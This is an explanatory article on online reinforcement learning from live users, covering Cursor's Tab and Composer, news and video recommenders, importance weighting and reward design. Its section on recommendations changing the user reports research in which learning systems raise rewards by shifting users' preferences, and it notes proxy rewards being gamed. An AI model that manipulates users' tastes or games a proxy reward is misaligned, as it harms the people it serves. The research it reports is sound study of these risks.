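# Online reinforcement learning from the users of live AI products

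## How live learning differs from ordinary model training

Live online reinforcement learning improves an AI product using the behaviour of its users. The developer records how users react to the model's output, turns the reactions into scores, adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely, and sends the adjusted model back to the same users, often within hours. Some recommender systems, which pick the articles, videos or advertisements a person sees, work this way. The method is rare among products built on large language models. ChatGPT and Claude run on versions that stay fixed between releases. The main exceptions are two models inside Cursor, a code editor.

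Suppose a programmer is writing a function to total an invoice. The editor sends the surrounding code to a model, which suggests the next line in grey: `total += item.price`. The programmer wants price times quantity, so they ignore the suggestion and keep typing. The editor records the surrounding code, the suggestion and the rejection. A scoring rule turns this record into a number, say +1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a rejected one. One rejection is weak evidence (the programmer may just have been typing fast), so the model's developer pools many records before training on them. Training on this rejection makes the model slightly less likely to suggest the same line in similar code. If the updated model passes its tests, it goes live in the same editor, and the programmer's next reaction is to the new version.

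Cursor runs a loop of this kind to train Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle takes about five hours and gathers billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor first used the technique on Tab, its code-completion model.

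### Weights, policies and rewards

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to produce text. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. A developer can test it, release it, or go back to it if a later one turns out worse.

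A policy is the same model seen as a rule for acting: given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a code-completion model the situation is the code around the cursor, and the actions are the suggestions it might show, including none. RLHF Book's *Definitions* writes this as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ in response to input $x$. A reward is the number that an action earns. When each action earns its reward at once, training tries to raise the average:

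$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Suppose that in the invoice function the policy shows line A 50% of the time, line B 30% and nothing 20%. Programmers accept A 20% of the times it appears and B 60%. With a reward of +1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection and 0 for showing nothing, A's average reward is −0.6 and B's is +0.2, so the policy's average is −0.24. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from A to B raises that average to −0.08. The programmers' reactions are enough to work out which way to move the probabilities, without anyone supplying the correct line.

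Users react only to what the model showed them, so it matters which version of the model produced the data. On-policy data comes from the version that the developer is updating, and off-policy data comes from any other version. If an old version showed a particular line of code once in a hundred similar situations and the new one would show it once in five, the old records contain very few reactions to that line. To estimate the new version's average reward from those records, the developer must count each of these reactions twenty times, so a single distracted programmer can skew the estimate. Short update cycles keep this problem small. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for Cursor's pace, saying that five hours is quick enough to keep the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy".

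Much of the writing on language models uses "on-policy" more loosely. The RLHF Book notes that the term can cover text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before the current stage of training began. The strict sense is the useful one for a product that changes several times a day.

### The usual sequence, and where user data goes

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, simplifies the usual development of a language model to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model first trains to predict text on a huge scale, then trains on examples of good answers. A common next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then trains against the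 reward model's scores. Developers usually repeat this process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes production teams repeatedly renewing their preference data, test prompts and reward models. Ordinary training is therefore also a loop, but a slow one, and the people giving the feedback need not be users of the product.

After training, the developer freezes the weights and tests the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks on a new ChatGPT model: benchmark tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model so that the company can compare results. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had five major updates of this sort in about a year. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* sets a stricter naming rule, under which a model ID always refers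 to the same set of weights and changed weights get a new ID. The request routing, safety filters and sampling code around the weights can still change, so a customer may notice a small shift in behaviour even though the weights have not changed.

In ordinary model training, companies collect conversations to train later models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that individual users' chats may train future models unless they opt out, while business and API data are excluded by default. OpenAI warns that even after opting out, a user who presses thumbs up or thumbs down can send the whole conversation to training. Anthropic's 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets consumer users choose whether their chats are used for training, and the company keeps the chats of those who agree for five years instead of 30 days. According to heise online's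 *Opt-out required*, Anthropic explains the longer period by saying that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. On that timetable, a user's complaint may wait many months before any model trained on it reaches the public.

A chat can be used for training without the user's reaction being used as a reward, which is a score for the model's answer. The chat might instead serve as text to imitate, as a question for a later model to practise on, or as an example for a filter that detects misuse.

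### From remembered names to constant updates

Companies describe several practices as learning from users. These practices differ in whether the model's weights change, whether the reward comes from real users of the current version, and how soon those users get the updated model.

| Practice | Do the weights change? | Reward from real users of the current version? | How soon does the update return? |
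|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or retrieved notes | No | No reward | No update; the notes can apply in the next chat |
| A/B test between versions | No; the test picks a finished set | Users' behaviour decides the choice but trains nothing | When the winning version goes to everyone |
| Batch feedback training | Yes | Usually from users of an earlier version | Weeks to years |
| Frequent updates from live users | Yes | Yes | Hours to days |
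| Update after every interaction | Yes | Yes | Almost at once |

A chatbot that remembers a user's name belongs in the top row. ChatGPT stores details that a user asks it to keep, and OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* adds that relevant information from past chats may go into new ones. The model receives the name as text, along with the user's question. In the newer system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process reads past chats, compiles notes and revises them over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. This feels like learning to the user, and in the everyday sense it is, but the model's weights don't change for any user. That makes mistakes easier to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a developer can delete a bad note or document but has no reliable way to remove one harmful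 pattern from a model's weights.

A/B tests differ less obviously from live learning, because users' behaviour affects which weights the company releases. If a company ran these tests every week and always kept the winner, its models would drift towards whatever users favoured. But each test only chooses between existing checkpoints. Its result carries far less information than separate scores for a million suggestions, and it doesn't show how to change the weights.

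Suppose a developer retrains a model every January on the previous year's chats. If the training only imitates good conversations, there is no reward and so no reinforcement learning. If it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as rewards, users were rating a version that the retraining replaces, and some wait a year for their ratings to affect the model. This second case is a slow form of batch feedback training. A faster example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which included users' thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal.

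Research on logged conversations falls in the same row. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) builds on the observation that a model often answers better once it has seen the user's follow-up message, and trains the model towards that better answer. The paper tests this on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so the users were real but were talking to a different model from the one in training.

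Cursor updates its Composer model on a five-hour cycle, and its Tab model gets several updates a day, according to Wilf-Townsend (2025) in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. The line between live learning and batch training is a matter of convention, and a model updated every two weeks from its own users' ratings would be hard to classify. More frequent updates leave less time to inspect the data before it changes the product.

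Updating a large model after every interaction is still mostly an idea. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) argues that because each update is expensive, it makes sense to collect a large batch first. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most to continuous updating. A model keeps answering requests while a second model reads the user's next message, scores the previous answer +1, 0 or −1, and passes the score to a separate training process. New weights replace the old at set points, so users never wait for training. In an experiment with simulated users, the model adapted to individual preferences within about 10 sessions. The experiment does not show how the system would handle real people who are inconsistent, or who say nothing when an answer is bad.

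### Two meanings of "online"

Most research on "online reinforcement learning" of language models involves no live users. In this research, "online" describes how fresh the training samples are. *Humanline* (2025) defines online on-policy training as drawing samples from the current policy and labelling them with feedback from a source such as a reward model or an automatic checker. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise uses the term for training in which a model tries out lines of reasoning and a reward model scores them. All of this can happen before anyone outside the company developing the model has used it.

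*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats being online in this sense as a matter of degree. It varies $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the practice answers. At $s = 1$, every answer comes from the newest weights, and training is fully online. At $s = \infty$, all the answers come from the starting model, and training is offline. The starting model solved 47.4% of the problems on Math500, a mathematics test. Offline training raised this to 53.7%, while the online and in-between settings, including $s = 100$, all reached between 57% and 59%.

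So fresh samples helped, but they did not have to be perfectly fresh. This does not establish that Cursor could relax its five-hour cycle. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives the same result every time, whereas Jackson and colleagues describe their reward from users as noisy even when the data is on-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on general requests, using prompts that real people had written in WildChat, but a reward model scored the answers and those people never saw them.

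Training on human feedback does not always mean learning from a product's users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, used the phrase "iterated online RLHF" for repeated rounds in which people compared answers from the newest models and the comparisons went into training the next ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes these rounds as weekly. That is fast, and the feedback concerned recent versions of the model, but it came from crowdworkers hired to compare answers. In a live product, a programmer who rejects a line of code while trying to get an invoice to add up provides a reward signal without intending to.

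Some researchers use "online" to mean learning after release. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose updating a deployed model's weights using its experience. The model writes down lessons from its past attempts, and training then builds those lessons into the next version. Their method uses no reward, and they tested it on two text-based puzzle games, without product users.

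## Recommender systems that learn from clicks

Websites were learning from live users years before anyone trained a language model that way. By early 2016 Microsoft was choosing top stories for its MSN homepage with a model it updated every five minutes from readers' clicks. Recommendation suits this kind of learning because the system picks from a list of existing items and a click usually comes quickly or not at all. Recommender engineers were therefore among the first to face the problems of any product that learns from its users, starting with what to do about options that hardly anyone has tried.

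### Why a recommender has to experiment

Suppose a news site has three articles for its top slot and has shown each of them to 20 readers. The last column holds the true click rates, which the site doesn't know.

| Article | Displays | Clicks | Observed click rate | True click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on pensions | 20 | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| B, on a local election | 20 | 1 | 5% | 4% |
| C, a phone review | 20 | 0 | 0% | 8% |

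C is the best article but has been unlucky. An article with a true click rate of 8% gets no clicks from 20 readers about 19% of the time. If the site always shows the article with the best record, it will show A, perhaps switch to B for a while, and never go back to C, because C's record can't improve while nobody sees it. Over the next 10,000 displays the site gets about 500 clicks, but it would have gotten about 800 by showing C. More data collected this way doesn't help, because none of it is about C.

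The remedy is exploration. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks an article at random for a small share of displays, say 10%, and shows the current favourite the rest of the time. Out of 10,000 displays, about 333 random ones go to C and bring in about 27 clicks, enough to show that C is better than A. Once the site has switched to C, every 1,000 random displays bring in about 23 fewer clicks than showing C each time would. Upper-confidence-bound methods explore more selectively. They add a bonus to each article's observed click rate, for example $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ displays, and show the article with the highest total. All three articles start with a bonus of 0.22. A's bonus shrinks each time A appears while C's stays the same, so the site soon shows C again.

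Readers also differ. Say half of them are young and click C 14% of the time and A 1% of the time, while the older half click C 2% of the time and A 9%. Showing C to everyone gets clicks 8% of the time, but showing C to the young and A to the old raises that to 11.5%. A system that learns such a rule is solving a contextual bandit problem (the name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine). In each round it observes a context, here the reader, chooses an action, and learns the reward of that action only. The standard model also assumes that the choice in one round has no effect on the readers in later rounds.

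Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied this idea to the front page of Yahoo. Their algorithm, LinUCB, gives each article $a$ a score for a reader whom a list of numbers $x$ describes:

$$\hat\theta_a^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$$

The first term is the predicted click rate, computed from weights $\hat\theta_a$ learned from earlier readers of that article. The second is the exploration bonus. The matrix $A_a$ summarises the readers who have seen the article, so the bonus is large when few of them resembled the current reader. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the system explores.

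To test LinUCB, the researchers used a log of about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009. Yahoo had picked these visitors at random and shown them randomly chosen articles. The researchers replayed the log one visit at a time. If LinUCB picked the article that Yahoo had shown, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the visit. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, the visits they counted were a fair sample of those LinUCB would have encountered.

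LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy method that ignored who the reader was. Most of that gain came from using information about the reader, since ε-greedy with the same information earned 10.8% more clicks than the version without it. Careful exploration mattered more when data was scarce. With 1% of the data for learning, a version of LinUCB that shared some weights between articles gained 20.1%, compared with 8.8% for the matching ε-greedy method. These results come from replayed logs, and the evaluation treats visits as independent, so they provide little evidence about readers who come back every day.

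### Microsoft's loop on live traffic

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which ran live. The system has four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. It chooses an article and records the probability $p$ of that choice. It waits a fixed time for a click, then stores the context, action, reward and probability together. A learning program updates the policy from these records, and the web servers fetch the new version.

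On MSN, the service used ε-greedy with ε at 33%, so about a third of the time it filled the top slot with a random story from the editors' current list. It waited the same ten minutes for every click so that the data didn't favor clickbait, which attracts quick clicks that would otherwise reach the learner before slower clicks on other stories.

In a two-week A/B test, the service raised the click rate over the editors' ordering by more than 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another part, which had ten times the traffic. The media site Complex got over 30% more clicks than with its editors' choices, and an advertising company, TrackRevenue, got 18% more revenue than with a bandit that ignored context. The comparisons with editors don't separate the effect of personalising the page from the effect of reacting faster. Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of staying current separately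 by training a policy on one day of MSN data and then leaving it unchanged. The next day, its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained on that day's data, and the day after, it was 46%. News goes stale unusually fast, so frequent updating probably helps less in most other settings.

The team also found that small logging errors greatly distort estimates of a policy's performance. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, overriding the algorithm. If the log records the editors' story next to the algorithm's probability, the record is wrong. When the researchers simulated this error in 10% of the training data, their estimate was off by a factor of three.

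### Learning from an older policy's records

The stored probability matters because a new policy must learn mostly from records that an older one produced. With the same three articles, for example, the old policy might have made 10,000 displays, mostly of A, while the new one would mostly show C.

| Article | Old policy | New policy | Weight (new ÷ old) | Clicks recorded | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
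| A | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 400 | 100 |
| B | 15% | 10% | 0.67 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 5% | 70% | 14 | 40 | 560 |

The raw log has 500 clicks, a rate of 5%. That is the old policy's rate and tells the site little about the new one. Multiplying each click by the importance weight, which is the new policy's probability divided by the old policy's, gives 700 clicks, or 7%. This is what the new policy would earn: 20% of 5%, plus 10% of 4%, plus 70% of 8%. The general rule takes one line. Writing $\beta$ for the old policy and $\pi$ for the new one,

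$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;=\; \sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\,r(a)$$

The left side is the new policy's average reward, and the right side is an average over the old policy's choices, which the log contains. Another reason to explore is that the rule fails if the old policy never showed C, since the log then has no data on C to weight.

The weights make the estimate noisy. Six extra clicks on C would be an ordinary fluctuation among its 500 displays, but each counts fourteen times, so together they would raise the estimate from 7% to 7.8%. Six extra clicks on A would barely change it. The spread of the weighted rewards depends on $\pi(a)^2/\beta(a)$, so it grows quickly as the old policy's probability shrinks. If the old policy had shown C 0.5% of the time, the weight would be 140 and the estimate would depend on about four clicks.

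The noise gets worse when rewards depend on a sequence of choices, because the weights multiply. Ten choices in a row with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 1,024. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, limit this noise by keeping only a few of the weights in the product. On a public music dataset, this gave higher estimated rewards per listening session than keeping a single weight, but they did not test it on live listeners.

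Importance weights also let a developer check a new policy before any user sees it. As data arrives, the Decision Service can score many candidate policies on the same log, whereas an A/B test needs new traffic for each candidate. Microsoft built the service so that a customer could withdraw a policy that performed worse than a trusted one.

### YouTube's correction

YouTube applied this method to a catalogue of millions of videos. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a model that nominates videos, which a separate model then ranks for the page. It trains with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each past action more likely in proportion to the reward $R$ that followed. With the importance weight included, the update for a viewer in state $s$ is

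$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\;R\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where the last factor is the direction in which to move the model's weights so that video $a$ becomes more likely. The reward reflects clicks and watching over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video that the viewer doesn't click earns nothing.

In a small simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst items most often. Without the correction, the learner ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. By that formula, it picks the best item only 4.5% of the time and each of the two middle-ranked items 13.6% of the time. With the correction, it settles on the best item.

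The live system needed several compromises. Many different recommenders had produced the logs, some of them outside the team's control, so nobody had recorded the old probabilities. The engineers trained a second output of the model to estimate them. They used the weight for the current choice but not those for later choices, which added a small error but reduced noise, and they capped every weight at about 20. For exploration, they kept the most probable videos on the page and drew the rest at random from the other strong candidates, in proportion to the model's probabilities. They ruled out choosing completely at random because it could show people inappropriate videos.

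They also adjusted for YouTube showing many videos at once. Ordinary REINFORCE pushes the probability of the single best video towards 1, although a video only has to appear somewhere on the page. If the model draws $K$ times, a video with probability $\pi$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Training on that quantity multiplies each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$. With $K=16$, the update for a very unlikely video is 16 times as large, while the update for one that already has a probability of 50% is almost zero, which leaves probability for other good videos.

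| Change tested on live users | Time spent watching | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, and training on the results | +0.07% | |
| Adding the importance weight | No significant change | Videos viewed +0.53%; share of nominations from outside the top ranks nearly tripled |
| Adjusting for many videos per page | +0.85% | Videos viewed −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | |

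*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these effects can't be added together, because each improvement became the baseline for the next. As the theory predicts, the basic correction stopped the model from favouring videos merely because its predecessor had. Its benefit to viewers is less clear. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more, yet their most successful change reduced the number of videos viewed while raising watch time.

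### How ByteDance cut the delay to minutes

YouTube's model learned from events up to a day old. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system called Monolith to learn from events sooner. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Monolith* how a user's action reaches the model that serves them. A click goes into one data queue, and the details of the user and the item go into another. A joining program matches the two by a request key. Some actions come late, such as a purchase days after the advertisement, so the program keeps unmatched details on disk. Each matched pair becomes a training example. A training machine uses it to adjust its own copy of the weights, and the system regularly copies the changes to the machines that serve users.

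These models usually take up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute. But most of the weights are embeddings, each a list of numbers representing a single user, video or other item, and only a small fraction of them change each minute. Monolith therefore sends the changed embeddings about once a minute and the weights of the shared neural network once a day, when traffic is lowest. The engineers calculated that 100,000 changed embeddings come to about 400 megabytes. Recommendations therefore combine embeddings about a minute old with a network up to a day old, and the team saw no obvious loss of quality from this.

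To measure how much faster updates help, the researchers replayed a week of advertising data, training the model on the first five days and updating it through the last two. They scored it by AUC, the percent chance that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
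|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updating every five hours gives most of the benefit, and shortening the interval from an hour to half an hour adds almost nothing. In a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. This gain was far larger than in the replay, but the reason is unclear because Liu and colleagues report only the percentages. The live test supports continuous updating over batch training, but it didn't compare one-minute updates with hourly ones.

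Monolith's models learn to predict what users will do, so it is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. There is still a feedback loop, because the product uses those predictions to decide what to show, and the next update learns from how users react.

### Current practice at Kuaishou

Some newer systems train on rewards from live users. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses a recommender called OneRec that generates a short code for the next video, one piece at a time, as a language model generates words. The first version trained against a reward model, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the change to feedback from live users.

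The reward is based on watch time, adjusted because long videos get more of it. The system compares each viewing with the same person's record on videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and watched 15 of 20 similar videos for 40 seconds or less, the score is 0.75. Viewings with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get +1, those the user marks with "dislike" get −1, and the rest get 0.

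By then OneRec was serving a quarter of the app's traffic, enough to test whether a recommender learns better from reactions to its own choices. Kuaishou trained one model only on videos that its older recommender had picked and another on a mix that included OneRec's picks. Both models had about the same number of training examples. The table shows each model's change from the first version of OneRec in live A/B tests on the main app.

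| Measure | Trained on the older system's picks | Trained with OneRec's picks included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

This is good evidence from a live product that on-policy data helps, although the mix also included recommendations from other versions of OneRec. The results count against another of the report's claims, that rewards from real users avoid reward hacking. Real feedback removes the errors of a reward model, but watch time is still a proxy for what viewers value. In the first column, watch time rose by 1% while comments fell by 5%.

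Kuaishou's advertising systems go further towards continuous learning. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that updates itself continually with reinforcement learning and serves over 400 million users. It raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2% over the previous system, though that figure reflects a new architecture as well as the new training. *TAGR* (2026) describes a model for the company's live-stream advertisements that trains on a stream of user actions and periodically copies its new weights to the live service. In its reinforcement learning, the current model proposes candidates, a reward model scores them, and both learn from the same stream. Matveev and colleagues object that such designs teach a recommender to agree with its reward model, which is different from serving users well over time.

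Not everyone needs this pace. *TubiFM* (2026), from a video-streaming service, describes a recommender that its developers retrain once a day.

### When recommendations change the user

A contextual bandit treats each visit as independent of the ones before it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a Markov decision process, the more general model in reinforcement learning, an action can also affect the next situation. People fit this model better, since what they read today affects what they want to read tomorrow. A recommender can therefore raise its reward either by finding what a person already likes or by changing the person so that they are easier to please.

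Suppose a reader clicks on gardening articles 10% of the time and on celebrity gossip 8% of the time, and each gossip article they see raises their gossip rate by one percentage point, up to 20%. Over 30 displays, gardening earns 3 clicks on average and gossip earns 5.2. A system that maximises total clicks over the 30 displays will choose gossip. One that maximises only the next click starts with gardening, but if it shows three gossip articles while exploring, the gossip rate reaches 11% and it switches to gossip too. The system can't determine from the click log whether the reader already had this taste or its recommendations created it. The average click rate also rises if people who rarely click leave.

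Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will exploit this kind of influence. They argue that it depends on the whole training procedure, and that rewarding only immediate results isn't a reliable safeguard. In their simplest test, an agent chooses between two actions, one of which always gives a higher immediate reward but lowers the next one. An agent that maximizes only immediate reward should always choose that action. But agents sometimes chose the other one under population-based training, which runs several copies of a learner and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Copies that had improved their own future conditions scored better and survived. In a simulated recommender whose suggestions changed users' interests, population-based training improved the system's scores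 partly by shifting those interests. Moving the learners between groups of users removed the effect, because no learner then benefited from its own influence.

The result is relevant to ordinary product development. A company adds an outer loop of this kind when it runs two versions on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with more clicks. If a version changes its own group in ways that lead to more clicks, those clicks count in its favor.

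Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would shift under an unreleased recommender. In their experiments, both the users and the rules by which their preferences changed were simulated. A system that maximised long-run engagement pushed users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalising the system for moving preferences far from where they would otherwise have drifted reduced this effect while keeping much of the engagement. The method also requires someone to decide which preference changes are acceptable, because this can't be determined from clicks.

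One reply to these worries is that real recommenders don't plan far enough ahead. YouTube's reward covered 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to reward keeping someone watching this evening but too short to reward changing their tastes over months. This weakens the case for deliberate long-term influence, but it doesn't rule out drift like that in the gossip example or selection through A/B tests.

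Developers also track longer-term measures. On MSN, visits per user and visit length held steady or improved while clicks rose, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that clicks agreed with longer-term goals. This is decent evidence that the service wasn't tricking readers into clicks they regretted, since annoyed readers tend to leave, but readers who have acquired a habit of reading gossip also come back more often.

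Field experiments on people's attitudes give mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content people saw on X. Over ten days, this shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Ranking can therefore shift attitudes at least slightly in some conditions. Neither experiment tests whether a recommender had learned in training to shift attitudes because doing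 so raises its reward. The evidence for that is still mainly theory and simulation. The same concern applies to chat assistants that learn from their users' approval.

### What carries over to language models

The same logging practice applies directly to language models. A language model computes the probability of every token it writes, so its developer can store the exact probabilities, which YouTube had to estimate. Exploration also takes almost no extra work, because these models normally sample their words from a probability distribution and so give varied answers to similar requests.

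Correcting old data is much harder for a language model, because an answer is a long sequence of choices and the weights for each choice multiply. If a new version makes each token of a 200-token answer just 2% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is about 52. Fast release is therefore more valuable for a language model than for a news page, and Cursor uses short cycles to keep its data close to on-policy. But Monolith's method of sending only the embeddings that changed doesn't help much, since training a language model usually changes parameters throughout the network.

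The bigger difference is that MSN's model could only choose from tens of articles that editors had already approved. Microsoft could therefore let it pick at random a third of the time, and the worst outcome was a dull story at the top of the page. A language model writes something new each time, which nobody has checked, and a random choice by a coding agent might delete a file.

Clicks are also plentiful and easy to interpret. In a replay of MSN's data, the learned policy outperformed the editors after 65,000 interactions, which take about a minute to collect at 1,000 requests per second. Each click referred to a single article, whereas a thumbs-down on a page of text doesn't show which sentence was wrong, and most users never press the button.

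When a language-model product chooses from a short, fixed list of options, the older methods apply with little change. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews systems that use bandits to decide which model should answer a request, which prompt to use or which tool to call. Such a bandit can keep learning from live users while the language model's weights stay fixed.

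## Cursor Tab: training code completion on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab is the clearest published case of a language model whose weights change within hours in response to its users. The editor calls the model each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

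Cursor described the training in a September 2025 report. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint to users and collect their acceptances and rejections for the next step. This allows 12 to 16 steps a day, with an average of 25 to 33 million requests available for each, though not every request leads to a suggestion.

### Scoring a suggestion

Cursor wanted to reduce unwanted suggestions, which waste the programmer's time and attention. To do this, the reward had to penalize rejected suggestions. If acceptance earned 1 and everything else earned 0, showing a suggestion could never score lower than showing nothing, so the model would learn to suggest something at every keystroke.

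Let $t$ be the lowest chance of acceptance at which a suggestion is worth showing. An accepted suggestion earns $1-t$, a rejected one earns $-t$, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$p(1-t) + (1-p)(-t) = p - t$$

If $t = 0.25$, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one gets −0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is better than showing nothing. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, which is worse. Training on these rewards favours showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above $t$, so nobody has to calculate $p$. The 25% threshold is the example in Cursor's report, and the company hasn't published the full rule it uses in production.

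Where should $t$ come from? Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a threshold from the programmer's time. Say it takes $V$ seconds to read a suggestion, $W$ seconds to write the code by hand and $E$ seconds to fix up an accepted suggestion. Without the suggestion, the programmer spends $W$. With it, they spend $V + pE + (1-p)W$ on average, leaving out any wait for it to appear. The time saved is the difference:

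$$p(W-E) - V = (W-E)\left(p - \frac{V}{W-E}\right)$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If reading takes 2 seconds, writing takes 10 and fixing takes 2, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. Showing the 40% suggestion then saves 1.2 seconds on average, and showing the 10% one wastes 1.2 seconds.

The reward $p - t$ is proportional to the time saved only if $W - E$ is about the same for every suggestion, and in practice it varies. For a long block that takes 6 seconds to read, 60 to write and 12 to fix, the threshold is 12.5%, so fixing $t$ at 25% would hold back some blocks worth showing. Setting $t$ separately for each suggestion would require predicting these times, which is hard. Mozannar and colleagues' best model for predicting reading time from usage records explained only 13% of the variation.

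### From scores to new weights

The scores don't say how to change the model, and the programmer's reaction isn't a formula that anyone can differentiate. Policy gradient methods get around this. They rely on the following identity for the average reward $J(\theta)$ of a model with weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

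The gradient is an average over many cases. Each case contributes the change in the weights that would make the model's output $y$ in situation $x$ more likely, multiplied by the reward. A positive reward makes the output more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely. The identity holds because the average reward is a sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over possible outputs, only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and $\nabla\pi$ equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. YouTube's recommender used the same update with an importance weight added.

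Suppose that in one kind of code the model shows a particular suggestion half the time and nothing the other half. A single number $z$, the log-odds of showing the suggestion, controls the choice. When the model shows the suggestion, the last factor in the formula is 0.5. Each acceptance therefore raises $z$ by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and each rejection lowers it by 0.125, both multiplied by a small step size. Showing nothing has a reward of 0 and leaves $z$ unchanged. One acceptance cancels three rejections, so $z$ stays the same on average when programmers accept the suggestion a quarter of the time. Before multiplying by the step size, the average change per display is +0.075 at 40% acceptance, which makes the suggestion more common, and −0.075 at 10%, which makes it less common.

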